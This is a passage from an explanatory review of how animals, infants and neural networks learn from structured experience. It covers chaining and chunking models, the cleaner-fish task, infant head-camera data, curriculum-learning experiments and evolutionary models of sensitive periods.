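| Where the animal enters the task | Learning time | Attempts |
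|---|---|---|
| Always at the first step | *m*ˡ | 10,000 |
| At a random step | *m* × *l* × (*l* + 1) / 2 | 100 |
| At the last step it hasn't learned yet | *m* × *l* | 40 |

A squirrel that finds a nut with a cracked shell starts near the end of the sequence, so it can learn to pry the shell open before it learns to crack one. Animal trainers create the same advantage by teaching the last step first. They can also start with the first step if they reward it at the beginning and later require more steps for the same reward. In experiments using this second method with macaques and pigeons, the number of attempts rose roughly in proportion to sequence length, as the model predicts. However, only five of seven pigeons in one experiment learned a four-step sequence.

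Inherited biases can shorten learning too. An animal that tries only five of its ten behaviours needs about 5⁴ = 625 attempts instead of 10⁴ = 10,000. Young squirrels can't open nuts, but from the start they handle them mostly by rotating, biting and prying. Genes could also make young animals explore more than old ones, or make a hunting species more inclined to wait.

Without such help, an easy task can prevent an animal from learning a harder one. A young predator that is often rewarded for catching small prey with a single action may stop practising the longer sequence that would catch large prey. The claim that chaining produces nearly optimal behaviour therefore depends heavily on suitable inherited parameters and data. Enquist and colleagues largely agree with Lotem and Halpern on this point, although they doubt that animals need special cognitive mechanisms for complex behaviour.

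### Learning the surroundings before food appears

Chaining starts only when the animal finds food. In *The evolution of continuous learning of the structure of the environment*, Kolodny, Edelman and Lotem (2014) compared chaining with two other strategies in simulated foraging worlds. A simple reinforcement learner associated food only with what came immediately before it. A continuous learner formed associations in the same way as the others, but also recorded which things tended to follow which, even when they had nothing to do with food.

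Chaining and continuous learning had an advantage over simple reinforcement learning in worlds with enough structure. Continuous learning did best when food was rare and learning time was short.

To see why, suppose the imagined forager often walks a path past five landmarks to a fruit tree that is usually bare. It has 20 walks to learn from, and one walk is enough to record the order of the landmarks. With chaining, as with Q-learning, value spreads back from the fruit by only one landmark per walk.

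| First fruit found on | Chaining covers the whole path after | Continuous learning covers it after |
|---|---|---|
| Walk 1 | Walk 5 | Walk 1 |
| Walk 10 | Walk 14 | Walk 10 |
| Walk 18 | Walk 22, too late | Walk 18 |

The simple learner never gets beyond the last landmark. Chaining soon catches up with continuous learning if fruit is common, but if fruit is rare, the first find may come so late that only the continuous learner can still use it. The difference grows if the forager takes ten paths equally often, because chaining then needs about 40 walks after the first find instead of four.

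The continuous learner's advantage also depends on structure in the environment, because if the order of the landmarks changed with every walk, the learner would fill its memory with links that predicted nothing. The learner needs an inherited motivation to learn without food, much like the curiosity in Singh and colleagues' simulations.

Some animals seem to store more than a value for each option. Lotem and Halpern describe an experiment in which house sparrows learned that the colour of sand indicated how likely they were to find food, how much there would be and how long it would take to handle. The birds used all three kinds of information when the food was hidden, but only the handling time when they could see it. A single learned value for each colour would have led to the same choices in both tests. Lotem and Halpern think the sparrows matched their situation to similar ones in memory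 and used those to predict what would happen next. This fits a network of links, although the experiment didn't test how the birds stored the information.

### Combinations with their own meaning

A link from one thing to the next isn't always enough to predict an outcome. Suppose red fruit is sweet and soft fruit is sweet, but fruit that is both red and soft is rotten. The forager's error-correcting rule adds up the weights of the cues present, so if it predicts 1 for redness and 1 for softness, it must predict 2 for the rotten fruit. Chunking solves this by storing a combination as a unit with its own meaning. A "red and soft" unit with a weight of −2 would bring the prediction to zero.

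In *Evolution of protolinguistic abilities as a by-product of learning to forage*, Kolodny, Edelman and Lotem (2015) added chunking to continuous learning and tested it in a range of virtual environments. They found that foraging could favour the kind of hierarchical sequence learning that language requires. According to Lotem and Halpern, chunks helped only in environments with enough structure, where combinations were more informative than single elements.

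The same three researchers published two related models that year. One simulated innovation in animals, and the other learned language and reproduced a range of findings about how people use it. Together, the models make it plausible that an ability needed for language first evolved because it helped animals find food. But the researchers designed each new mechanism themselves, so the models can't show that evolution took this route.

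Chunking has two costs. The first is the number of possible chunks. With *n* elements, each one can be in or out of a combination, which gives 2ⁿ possibilities. Leaving out the empty combination and the *n* single elements gives

number of possible chunks = 2ⁿ − 1 − *n*

Three elements can form four chunks, but 20 can form 1,048,555. If order matters, 20 elements have about 6.6 × 10¹⁸ possible arrangements, even without repeats. In Lotem and Halpern's account, forgetting limits how many a learner keeps, because a combination that seldom recurs fades before it becomes permanent.

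The second disadvantage is lost generalisation. Suppose the forager has already stored "red and soft" as a chunk and then finds that soft red fruit is sweet. If it links sweetness only to the chunk, it learns nothing about hard red fruit, which is a problem if redness alone predicts sweetness.

### How early chunks close off routes

Lotem and Halpern illustrate the second drawback with a small network. We can read it as a map of the forager's forest, with two sleeping trees (X and Y), two river crossings (A and Z) and three clearings (B, C and D). Only B has fruit. The forager has made six trips.

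| Trip | Places stored separately | Places chunked early |
|---|---|---|
| X, A, B (fruit) | X → A → B | XA → B |
| X, A, C | X → A → C | XA → C |
| X, Z, D | X → Z → D | X → ZD |
| Y, A, D | Y → A → D | Y → AD |
| Y, Z, B (fruit) | Y → Z → B | Y → ZB |
| Y, Z, C | Y → Z → C | Y → Z → C |

Twelve different trips lead from a sleeping tree over a crossing to a clearing. A forager that stores the places separately can plan the six it has not made by combining links it already knows. Two of those six, X → Z → B and Y → A → B, lead to fruit. If a flood blocks the way from X to A, the forager can cross at Z instead.

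A forager with the early chunks can't do this. From X it knows only XA and ZD. It has gone from Z to B, but it stored that knowledge inside the chunk ZB, which it can reach only from Y. Both foragers made the same trips, so the difference comes entirely from how soon they formed chunks.

Lotem and Halpern chose these chunks by hand to illustrate the point. They report that large chunks also made behaviour rigid in the simulations of innovation. But chunking too little can prevent generalisation too. If each crossing consists of several stones and a log, the forager must first combine them into a single "crossing" before it can recognise that A and Z serve the same purpose.

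### Which client to serve first

Prat, Bshary and Lotem (2022), in *Modelling how cleaner fish approach an ephemeral reward task*, studied a natural problem in which the useful chunk and the harmful one are easy to identify. The bluestreak cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish, eats parasites off other fish. Some of these clients are residents, which wait their turn, and others are visitors, which leave if the cleaner doesn't serve them first. When one of each arrives, a cleaner gets two meals if it serves the visitor first, but usually only one if it starts with the resident.

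In the laboratory, researchers replace the clients with two coloured plates, each holding one food item. They remove the "visitor" plate if the fish eats from the other plate first. Both plates offer the same immediate reward, so a learner that counts only the immediate food from each choice has no reason to prefer either.

Prat and colleagues compared several simulated learners. One of them, a simple form of chaining, credited each choice with its own food and with the food from whatever the cleaner served next. The chance of choosing the visitor depended on the difference between the average values:

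chance of choosing visitor = 1 / (1 + e^(resident value − visitor value))

In the standard laboratory task, serving the visitor always leads to a second meal. Its value therefore approaches 2, while the resident's approaches 1. The formula then gives a 73% chance of choosing the visitor, so chaining is enough to solve this task.

On a reef, cleaners also meet pairs of residents, pairs of visitors and single clients. To see how this affects the credit, suppose 100 laboratory trials include 50 mixed pairs, 25 pairs of residents and 25 pairs of visitors, and the cleaner starts with the visitor in half the mixed pairs. It then serves a visitor 50 times, and 25 of those lead to another meal, so the average credit is 1.5. It serves a resident 100 times, and 25 of those lead to another meal, so the average credit is 1.25.

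On the reef, a new client can also arrive right after the last one, which adds credit to both types. The last row below applies the same method to a reef where each of two places has a 25% chance of holding a visitor, a 25% chance of holding a resident and a 50% chance of being empty.

| Task | Visitor's average credit | Resident's average credit | Chance of choosing visitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, mixed pairs only | 2 | 1 | 73% |
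| Laboratory, all kinds of pairs | 1.5 | 1.25 | 56% |
| Reef | 1.79 | 1.78 | 50% |

Serving the visitor first is still an advantage in mixed pairs, but it doesn't show in the averages. The chaining learner registers that another meal followed, but not which client provided it. In the simulations, this learner failed the natural task at every client density and with every mix of clients.

A learner that chunks can store "visitor, then resident" as a unit, which is worth two meals whatever happens with other pairs. Simulated cleaners' preference for visitors rose sharply once they had formed this unit.

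An earlier analysis by Quiñones and colleagues had concluded that cleaners need a separate representation for each combination of clients. This also limits what Enquist and colleagues' result can explain. Their model would solve the reef task if the cleaner treated "a visitor and a resident are both waiting" as one situation, because serving the visitor would then lead to a situation with a resident still waiting. But Enquist and colleagues assume that the learner can already recognise situations, which is the hard part of this task.

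### Forming chunks too soon or too late

In Prat and colleagues' model, the cleaner forms a chunk when one client follows another clearly more often than chance would predict. If *M* is the number of events so far, and *P*(V) and *P*(R) are the shares of them that are visitors and residents, the rule for "visitor, then resident" is

number of times seen > *M* × *p* + *C* × √(*M* × *p* × (1 − *p*)), where *p* = *P*(V) × *P*(R)

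The first term is the number expected by chance, and the square root is the usual spread around it. The chunking parameter *C* sets how far above chance the count must be. The cleaner must also have seen the sequence at least ten times.

Suppose that out of 1,000 events, 20% are visitors and 30% are residents. Chance alone would produce 60 cases of a visitor followed by a resident on average, with a standard deviation of 7.5, and the same for the reverse order. Suppose also that the cleaner has met "visitor, then resident" 90 times and "resident, then visitor" 65 times.

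| *C* | Count needed | Chunks formed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64 | Both |
| 2 | 75 | Visitor, then resident |
| 5 | 98 | Neither |

The reverse sequence occurs because a new visitor sometimes arrives just after the cleaner has served a resident. A cleaner that stores this sequence as a chunk will sometimes serve a resident first in the hope of a second meal, but the waiting visitor usually leaves. If the misleading chunk is worth 1.6 meals on average, the chance of choosing the visitor falls from 73% to 60%.

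Prat and colleagues tested 1,000 values of *C* between 0 and 5 for each combination of client density and share of visitors, and identified the value that gave the strongest preference for visitors. *C* never mutated, so this was a search by the researchers, not a simulation of evolution.

The best value of *C* depended on the reef. It rose with the share of trials in which a visitor and a resident arrived together, which explained 78% of its variation. When mixed pairs were rare, the misleading chunk was unlikely to form, so a low *C* let the cleaner learn the useful one quickly. When mixed pairs were more common, the cleaner needed stronger evidence. Values of 0.5 and 2.5 each did poorly in most conditions.

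When the share of mixed pairs exceeded about 30%, no value of *C* produced even a 60% preference for visitors. If visitors and residents are equally common, the share passes that level when clients fill more than about 77% of the places. A cleaner loses little by failing to prefer visitors under these conditions, since another client nearly always arrives.

This is the clearest demonstration in these studies that a learning parameter has to match the data distribution, because the learning procedure stays the same and the best setting changes only with the clients. The model leaves out forgetting, but Prat and colleagues argue that faster forgetting would also prevent misleading chunks while losing rare useful ones, so the cleaner would face the same trade-off.

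### Real cleaners and other species

Cleaner fish vary greatly in how well they do the laboratory task. Adults tend to do better than juveniles, and fish from some parts of a reef do better than those from others. The best predictor of success is the density of cleaners where a fish was caught. Where there are more cleaners, each has fewer clients, and in the model, a low *C* and fast chunking are then favoured. The model therefore correctly predicts that cleaners from these places learn the task faster.

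Brain size also fits the model, though less obviously. Fish with relatively large forebrains tended to solve the task where cleaners were common but fail it where cleaners were scarce and clients plentiful, so a large forebrain did not simply make fish better at every task. Prat and colleagues suggest that the fish with large forebrains had adapted better to local conditions, which in the second case meant forming chunks slowly.

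These comparisons support the model only indirectly, because it explains field results that were already known. Chaining is also enough for the standard task, so success in it doesn't prove that a fish uses chunks. Truskanov and colleagues provided a better test by giving cleaners the mixture in the second row of the table above, in which half the pairs are mixed and a quarter are of each of the other two kinds. With this mixture, chaining gives at best a slight preference for visitors, whereas the chunking model did well. A few cleaners solved the task, although the fish did worse overall than in the standard one. This is evidence that some cleaners can chunk, but it comes from a small number of fish.

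The number of clients also varies greatly between years and between nearby parts of a reef, which makes it hard for genes to specify one best value of *C*. Selection may instead have produced a way to adjust *C*. For example, a cleaner might form chunks more readily after visitors leave without being served, since those are the conditions in which it needs to learn the difference. Prat and colleagues proposed this but did not simulate it.

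Researchers have tested other species only on the standard task. In one comparison, adult cleaners outperformed capuchin monkeys, chimpanzees and orangutans, though capuchins and African grey parrots have since solved some versions. Pigeons and rats do much better if the experimenter adds a delay between their choice and the first food. Both meals then come close together after the delay, which may help the animal connect them with its choice. These results don't show which species can chunk, because chaining alone could produce all of them. To find out whether parrots and capuchins can chunk, researchers would need to test them on the version with all kinds of pairs.

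Some evidence from outside this task comes from butterflies. *Heliconius* species differ in how well they tell combinations of cues apart. Lotem and Halpern suggest that the better ones needed this ability because they specialise in a narrow range of flowers, which they must distinguish from many others in the forest. Their theory predicts this match between parameters and data, but this is again an explanation after the fact.

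### Why people learn sequences so quickly

Lotem and Halpern attribute people's faster sequence learning to different settings of a mechanism they share with other animals. Ghirlanda, Lind and Enquist had instead proposed that in other animals each event leaves a memory trace that fades, and the animal responds to whatever traces remain, without storing the order of events.

Suppose a trace starts at 1 and halves every second, and an animal hears B one second after A. The traces are then 0.5 for A and 1 for B, while the reverse order would leave 1 for A and 0.5 for B. The two patterns differ but overlap, so the animal easily confuses them. Ghirlanda and colleagues used this idea to successfully predict how accurately various species would perform in a wide range of experiments.

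Lotem and Halpern object that the traces are just as distinct in the first few trials as in the last, so the theory doesn't explain why animals need hundreds of trials. They conclude that the traces must gradually build lasting representations of the sequences, which would amount to chunks.

An ordinary error-correcting rule also learns slowly from overlapping inputs, which weakens this objection. Suppose food follows AB but not BA, the two are equally common, and the learning rate is 0.1. With the traces above, the forager's rule takes about 55 trials to halve its error on the difference between the two sequences, compared with about 14 for two separate sounds. If the animal has to choose a second later, when all the traces have halved again, learning the sequences to the same point takes about 220 trials. We would therefore expect slow learning from fading traces and a standard learning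 rule, even without chunks.

In Lotem and Halpern's account, A and B both send signals to several nodes in the memory network. The signal from A takes slightly longer to reach one node, so the two signals arrive there together when A comes first. Another node responds most strongly when B comes first. In most animals the difference is small, and both nodes respond to both orders.

Forgetting can enlarge this small difference. Suppose the matching node gains 1.1 each time the animal hears AB, the other node gains 1, and both lose 1 before the next hearing. The matching node then grows by a net 0.1 per hearing and reaches a threshold of 4 at the 30th, while the other never gets above 1. If better-timed signals raised the matching node's gain to 1.5, it would reach the threshold at the sixth hearing. A change in timing alone could thus turn a slow learner into a fast one. Lotem and Halpern think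 people may also strengthen these memories faster in contexts where order matters.

Ghirlanda and colleagues also argue that the huge number of possible sequences requires a memory capacity that perhaps only human brains have. Lotem and Halpern reply that the number of unordered combinations is also huge, yet other animals learn them. An animal also needs to store only the sequences it has met. Even if it met a new one every second for ten years, it would meet about 300 million, a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of 20 elements.

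Enquist and colleagues point out a more serious problem, which is that an animal that makes finer distinctions has less experience of each case. With 20 stimuli there are 400 possible sequences of two, so an animal meets each sequence only a twentieth as often, on average, as it meets each stimulus. Attention to order is then a disadvantage unless order carries useful information. They suggest that this is why most animals have limited general memory and evolve special memories where they need them. Clark's nutcracker, for example, hides up to 30,000 seeds in a season and can remember the locations for months, but it can't remember the colour of a light for much more than a minute.

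The same group has studied when representing the order of stimuli is useful. In *Sequence representation as an early step in the evolution of language*, Jon-And, Jonsson and colleagues (2023) simulated an organism that met sequences of stimuli and learned from feedback, such as whether a bug was edible. They fixed the number of learning opportunities in advance and measured performance at the end. Both groups therefore accept that the value of learning the order depends on the data and the time available.

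The trace account has better quantitative support so far because it predicted accuracy across many experiments. Lotem and Halpern's account has the advantage of explaining human and animal learning with one process, and the few cleaners that solved the harder task suggest that some animals represent order. But they explain the human difference with a diagram of how signals might arrive, rather than a simulation in which the timing of those signals evolves.

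## How early experience is selected and ordered

In most of the simulations described so far, the researchers decided which data the learner received and when. Nobody plans a human infant's first year this way, but experience still arrives in a fairly regular order because the infant's own growth limits what it can see, reach and attend to.

The order of the data may affect what a learner achieves, and so may the amount. Natural selection may also have shaped that order because it helps learning. These are separate claims, and evidence for one need not support the others.

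### How a growing body filters what an infant sees

Newborns have blurred vision, which sharpens about fivefold in the first six months. They can't sit up or move around, so carers hold them, and they spend much of their time looking at the carer's face, according to *What have we learned about infant visual attention*. Smith and Slone (2017), in *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*, describe how each new skill, such as reaching, crawling or walking, brings new things into view. Carers also adjust their faces and voices to what the infant can take in, as *EgoActive* reports. In the notation of the first section, *m* changes with age, so the data change even if the home stays the same.

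Jayaraman, Fausey and Smith (2015), in *The Faces in Infant-Perspective Scenes Change over the First Year of Life*, measured part of this change. They put small cameras on the hats of 22 infants aged 1 to 11 months in Indiana and examined one frame from every five seconds of video, 72,150 frames in all. The youngest infants had a face in view for nearly 15 minutes of every hour, and the oldest for about five. Most of the faces the youngest saw were less than two feet away, roughly the distance at which a newborn can make out the iris of an adult's eye.

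Jayaraman and colleagues combined these figures with published norms for how long infants are awake. By three months, an infant has been awake for about 800 hours and has had a face in view for about 210 of them, or 26%. By 11 months, the totals are 3,100 hours awake and 620 with a face in view. Between those ages, faces were in view for only 18% of waking time.

Smith and Slone report that some part of a person is in view as often for two-year-olds as for newborns, but hands gradually replace faces. In more than 85% of the images with hands, the hands are handling an object. *From faces to hands* (Fausey, Jayaraman and Smith, 2016) provides much of this evidence, based on 143 hours of video from 34 infants aged between one month and two years.

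The decline in faces also occurs outside Indiana. In *Comparing early face experiences across two communities*, Colwell and Smith (2026) compared 112,000 images from 44 infants, some in a US town and others in a crowded fishing village in India. The Indian infants saw fewer faces overall, but those faces belonged to more people. In both places, faces became rarer and more distant during the first year.

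A head camera records what is in front of an infant, which may differ from what the infant is looking at. Eye-tracking studies, mostly of short play sessions, find that only 2–12% of infants' visual attention goes to faces, according to *Making Machine Learning Accessible for Developmental Science*. The decline in face availability with age may be less steady during play than over a whole day, since *Non‐Linear Changes in Face Availability During Naturalistic Playtime Across the First Years* reports a more irregular pattern.

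Evidence that the early months matter comes from people born with cataracts, which block clear vision. Smith and Slone describe infants whose cataracts surgeons removed at two to six months. Their eyesight caught up with that of other children on many measures. As adults, however, they were still worse at recognising faces from the overall arrangement of the features, an ability that normally begins to emerge only at five to seven years. Years of seeing faces later in childhood had not made up for the missing months, so the timing of experience mattered as well as the amount. Because the cataracts had blocked clear views of everything, including faces, Smith and Slone can only conjecture that the lack of close-up faces caused the later difficulty.

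### A few objects seen many times

Infants see a few things very often and most things rarely. Three people account for about 80% of the faces in view during the first year. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found a similar pattern for objects in recordings of 87 mealtimes from 14 infants aged 7 to 11 months. They counted individual objects in eight categories, such as cups, spoons and chairs. On average, one object made up 48% of an infant's views of a category, and three objects made up 78%.

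An infant may learn what a cup is mostly from its own cup. But it sees that cup upright, upside down, half hidden and in different light, so some images of the same cup differ greatly. Ramirez and colleagues describe the resulting data as "lumpy", with clusters of similar images linked to one another. In their computational experiments, small artificial training sets with this mixture of similar and dissimilar images helped a learner recognise new members of a category. So the make-up of the data can matter even when its order and amount stay the same.

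The order of experience matters when infants learn words. In *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, Clerkin and Smith (2022) used the same mealtimes to study 40 object categories whose names children learn early. On average, the object appeared in 45% of meals, but someone said its name in only 7%. When someone did name it, the object was in view at some point during that meal 74% of the time.

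Clerkin and Smith suggest that infants first build a lasting memory of an object over many meals, and can then attach its name to it within a single meal. One way to picture this, using Lotem and Halpern's model, is that the memory of the cup would reach the threshold and stop fading, while a rare word with nothing to attach to would fade between meals. The recordings show that the data have the right pattern for such learning, but Clerkin and Smith did not test what the infants learned.

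### Whether a limited start helps

Elman (1993) made the best-known argument for a limited start in *Learning and development in neural networks*. He trained a small network to predict the next word in sentences from an artificial language, such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". To predict "see" instead of "sees", the network must retain the fact that "boys" is plural while it processes "who chase dogs". The network was recurrent, meaning that it received its own previous internal activity as an extra input, which served as its memory.

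The network failed when Elman trained it on the full language from the start. Elman then divided the training into five phases of 10,000 sentences. The first contained only simple sentences, and the share of complex sentences rose by 25 percentage points in each later phase. This time the network learned the language. Its predictions scored 0.852 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement with the true probabilities of the next word.

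Children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so Elman also tried limiting the network's memory instead of the data. The network received the full language, but at first he erased its memory after every three or four words. He lengthened this span in later phases until he no longer erased the memory at all. The first phase took 12 passes through the data instead of five, but the final result was just as good.

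Elman explains that a short memory filters what the network learns from. The network can't yet use long sentences, so it learns only from simple ones and short fragments. From these it learns to tell nouns from verbs and singular from plural. This knowledge rules out many wrong solutions once the network can use longer sentences. A child's poor memory might help with learning language for the same reason.

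Limited early experience can also teach a learner the wrong rule. In the earlier example of the forest where only soft red fruit is rotten, a forager that meets none of this fruit until late in life could learn that red or soft fruit is sweet, since that rule fits everything it has eaten. Elman reports that a network trained in this way typically learns the simpler rule and then can't change its weights to fit the exception.

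In *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, Rohde and Plaut (1997) tried to reproduce the benefit with almost the same type of network and couldn't. For each of six versions of an English-like language, they trained 20 networks that began with simple sentences and 20 that received 75% complex sentences from the start. Starting simple did not give better results on any version, and overall it gave worse ones. On the version closest to Elman's language, networks that started with complex sentences reduced their average error from 2.6 to 0.024, so they had clearly learned the task.

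The two studies differed in several settings.

| | Elman | Rohde and Plaut |
|---|---|---|
| Range of starting weights | −0.001 to 0.001 | −1 to 1 |
| Learning rate | 0.1 | 0.004 |
| Part of each weight change carried into the next | None | 90% |
| Measure of error during training | Squared difference | One suited to probabilities |
| Limits on which nouns go with which verbs | None | In five of the six versions |

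The last difference made it more useful to start with complex sentences. If only dogs bark, the words "who barks" indicate that the subject was a dog, which helps the network retain the subject across the gap. Rohde and Plaut found that the advantage of starting with complex sentences grew as more of the sentences contained such hints. They argue that recurrent networks learn short-range patterns first anyway, so simplifying the data for them is unnecessary.

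When Rohde and Plaut switched to settings close to Elman's, all their networks did far worse, with a squared error of around 0.1 compared with 0.004 under their own settings. Networks that started with complex sentences still did slightly better than those that started with simple ones. Elman's settings therefore probably explain why his network failed on the full language, but not why it succeeded when it started with simple sentences. Rohde and Plaut changed the settings together, so we can't tell from this test which one mattered most. The tiny starting weights are a plausible cause, because they let very little of the error signal reach the inner nodes.

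Rohde and Plaut did find one exception. Starting simple reduced the error from 0.105 to 0.064 when every sentence in the final language was complex and nothing in a relative clause depended on the main clause, not even singular or plural. They considered such a language unnatural. Their results on limited memory, the version of Elman's idea closest to child development, were only preliminary. In a longer paper, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (1999), they also challenged a well-known proof that learners can't work out a grammar from correct sentences alone. The proof doesn't apply if some sentences are predictably more common than others.

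The dispute shows that the best order depends on the learning parameters and on how the parts of the data relate to one another.

### Recent models trained on child-like data

The evidence that order helps is stronger for vision. In *Curriculum Learning with Infant Egocentric Videos*, Sheybani and colleagues (2023) trained models on head-camera video from infants, sorted by the infants' age. Models learned best when they began with video from the youngest infants. This order worked better than the reverse even when the researchers changed the training method, the frame rate or the length of each stage. They traced the benefit to what young infants see, which is simple and changes slowly.

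*Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes* (2025) describes a related approach that imitates an infant's immature eyes by training models on images that start out blurred and nearly colourless and gradually become sharp and colourful. A 2026 summary of the work reports that models given this infant-like start followed by standard training recognised objects and judged depth better than models given standard training alone. The advantage also held for kinds of images the models had not trained on.

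For language, the results are mixed. Researchers in the BabyLM challenge train language models on about as many words as a child encounters, at most 100 million. According to *BabyBabelLM* (2025), the first edition supplied sets of 10 million and 100 million words, and 39% of this text resembled what children encounter. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) found no consistent benefit from transcribed speech or speech addressed to children, and the models remained below human level on tests of grammar. *BabyBabelLM* also describes a German experiment in which complex constructions helped models learn grammar, while sentence fragments helped them learn words. The grammar result fits Rohde and Plaut better than Elman, although the experiment varied the mixture of sentences, not their order.

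Orhan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-supervised learning of video representations from a child's perspective*, trained models on video recordings from one child between the ages of 6 and 31 months. The models improved as the amount of video increased. Wilcox and colleagues (2025) conclude from the BabyLM challenge that language models can learn robust grammatical patterns from 100 million words or fewer, though not yet in the way children do.

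The video collections are still small compared with a child's experience. According to *EgoBabyVLM* (2026), the largest, BabyView, has more than 800 hours of video from 31 children, which is about as long as a three-month-old has been awake. An earlier model learned to connect some words with objects from only 61 hours of one child's video, although researchers still question how robust that learning was.

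### Training data made before birth

Some experience begins before an animal's eyes open, when cells in the retina fire in bursts that spread across it in waves. Neighbouring cells fire close together in time, much as they later do when the edge of an object moves across the eye, so the animal in effect makes its own training data. *ReWaRD* (2023) describes evidence that these retinal waves help to form the connections between the eye and the visual cortex.

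In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026) tested how much structure a learner could get from such waves. They trained transformers, networks with few built-in assumptions about images, on up to 160,000 simulated images of waves. At the implied rate of ten images per second, 160,000 images cover about four and a half hours of activity. The networks went through the images 100 times and learned to represent those less than a third of a second apart as similar and those further apart as different.

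After training, the networks' early layers distinguished edges by their angle, and later layers grouped unfamiliar objects by shape instead of colour. Each successive layer also responded to a larger area of the image, as in a newborn's visual system. The networks had none of these three features before training. They became stronger with more images, and none developed when the researchers scrambled the order of the images.

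The experiment therefore supports the claims about order and amount, but it tested order from moment to moment, not over months. The effect of scrambling is also unsurprising, because the learning rule is based on the assumption that images close in time belong together.

Pandey and colleagues go too far in concluding that genes need not have a central role in organising the visual system, because the waves also need an explanation. The simulator used settings based on recordings from chicks, and has different ones for ferrets, mice and turtles. Genes presumably influence the cells that produce the waves. If so, a genome too small to list the brain's connections could instead specify a simple source of data and a rule for learning from it.

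The fish that developed without neural activity could still respond to what they saw, so some visual abilities do not depend on such activity. Retinal waves may matter more for refining a large visual system than for producing basic responses.

### When an animal should stop gathering information

*Modeling the evolution of sensitive periods* explains that models of how these periods evolve are used to find which way of developing gives the highest average fitness. The models don't assume a sensitive period from the start.

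*Adaptive explanations for sensitive windows in development* describes a model by Willem Frankenhuis and Karthik Panchanathan in which a young animal's world is either safe or dangerous and stays that way. A fast body suits one of these worlds, and an armoured body suits the other. The animal inherits an estimate of which world it is in. At each step, it chooses between sampling a cue to improve this estimate and building a little more of one type of body. Its fitness depends on how well its finished body suits its world.

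Suppose the inherited estimate is a 50% chance of danger, and cues are right 75% of the time. The animal smells a predator, which is a cue of danger. By Bayes' rule, its new estimate is

chance of danger = (0.75 × 0.5) / (0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5) = 0.75

A second cue of danger raises the estimate to 90%, and a third raises it to 96%. The first cue raised the estimate by 25 percentage points and the third by only 6, so later experience has less effect even though the cues are equally reliable.

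Each cue also uses up a step of growth, which limits how many cues are worth sampling. Suppose the animal has ten steps. It first samples a fixed number of cues, then spends the remaining steps building for whichever world seems more likely. Each building step adds 1 to its fitness if it suits the world and subtracts 1 if it doesn't. With the figures above, one cue gives an average fitness of 9 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 4.5. With three cues, the animal chooses correctly 84% of the time and averages 4.8. With five, it has too few steps left for building, and the average falls to 4.0.

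| Inherited estimate | Cues right 55% of the time | Cues right 75% of the time | Cues right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% safe | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 70% safe | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 90% safe | 0 | 0 | 1 |

An animal born 90% sure that its environment is safe shouldn't sample cues that are right 75% of the time. One cue of danger would lower its estimate only to 75% safe, so it would still build the same body. Very reliable cues are worth sampling even when the animal starts out this confident, but one is enough. Plasticity therefore lasts longest when the inherited prior is uncertain and the cues are informative but imperfect.

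The full model likewise predicted an early sensitive period, in which animals sample cues before they commit. In the example with three cues, 16% still build a body suited to the wrong environment, but selection can favour this way of developing because it does best on average.

The prediction changes if the environment can change while the animal grows. Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2022) modeled this in *Sensitive periods, but not critical periods, evolve in a fluctuating environment*, and also let animals receive cues without giving up growth. Sensitive periods still evolved in the model, but critical periods, which end with a complete loss of plasticity, did not. Similarly, chicks that have imprinted on one object can still slowly come to prefer another.

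### Whether selection shaped the order

These models show how selection could time plasticity, but not that it arranged the data. Elman argues that it did. A long childhood is dangerous for the young and demanding for their parents, so selection should have eliminated it unless it brought some benefit, which could be better learning. But Elman's evidence for that benefit was the starting-small result, which Rohde and Plaut couldn't reproduce.

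The similar decline in faces in Indiana and India suggests that the order depends more on how infants grow than on local customs. But growth could impose an order for reasons unrelated to learning. Infants have to develop the muscles to sit before they can walk, and their eyes mature gradually. Sheybani and colleagues found benefits from slow, simple early input, but the order could have these benefits whether or not it evolved because of them.

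Selection could also have worked in the other direction, by fitting the learner to an order of experience that growth already imposed. In *An evolutionary model of sensitive periods when the reliability of cues varies*, Walasek, Frankenhuis and Panchanathan (2021) let the reliability of cues change with age and calculate when an animal should respond to them most strongly, to explain sensitive periods that come late, such as in adolescence. In a model of this kind, the timing of the data is fixed and only the learner's response to it evolves.
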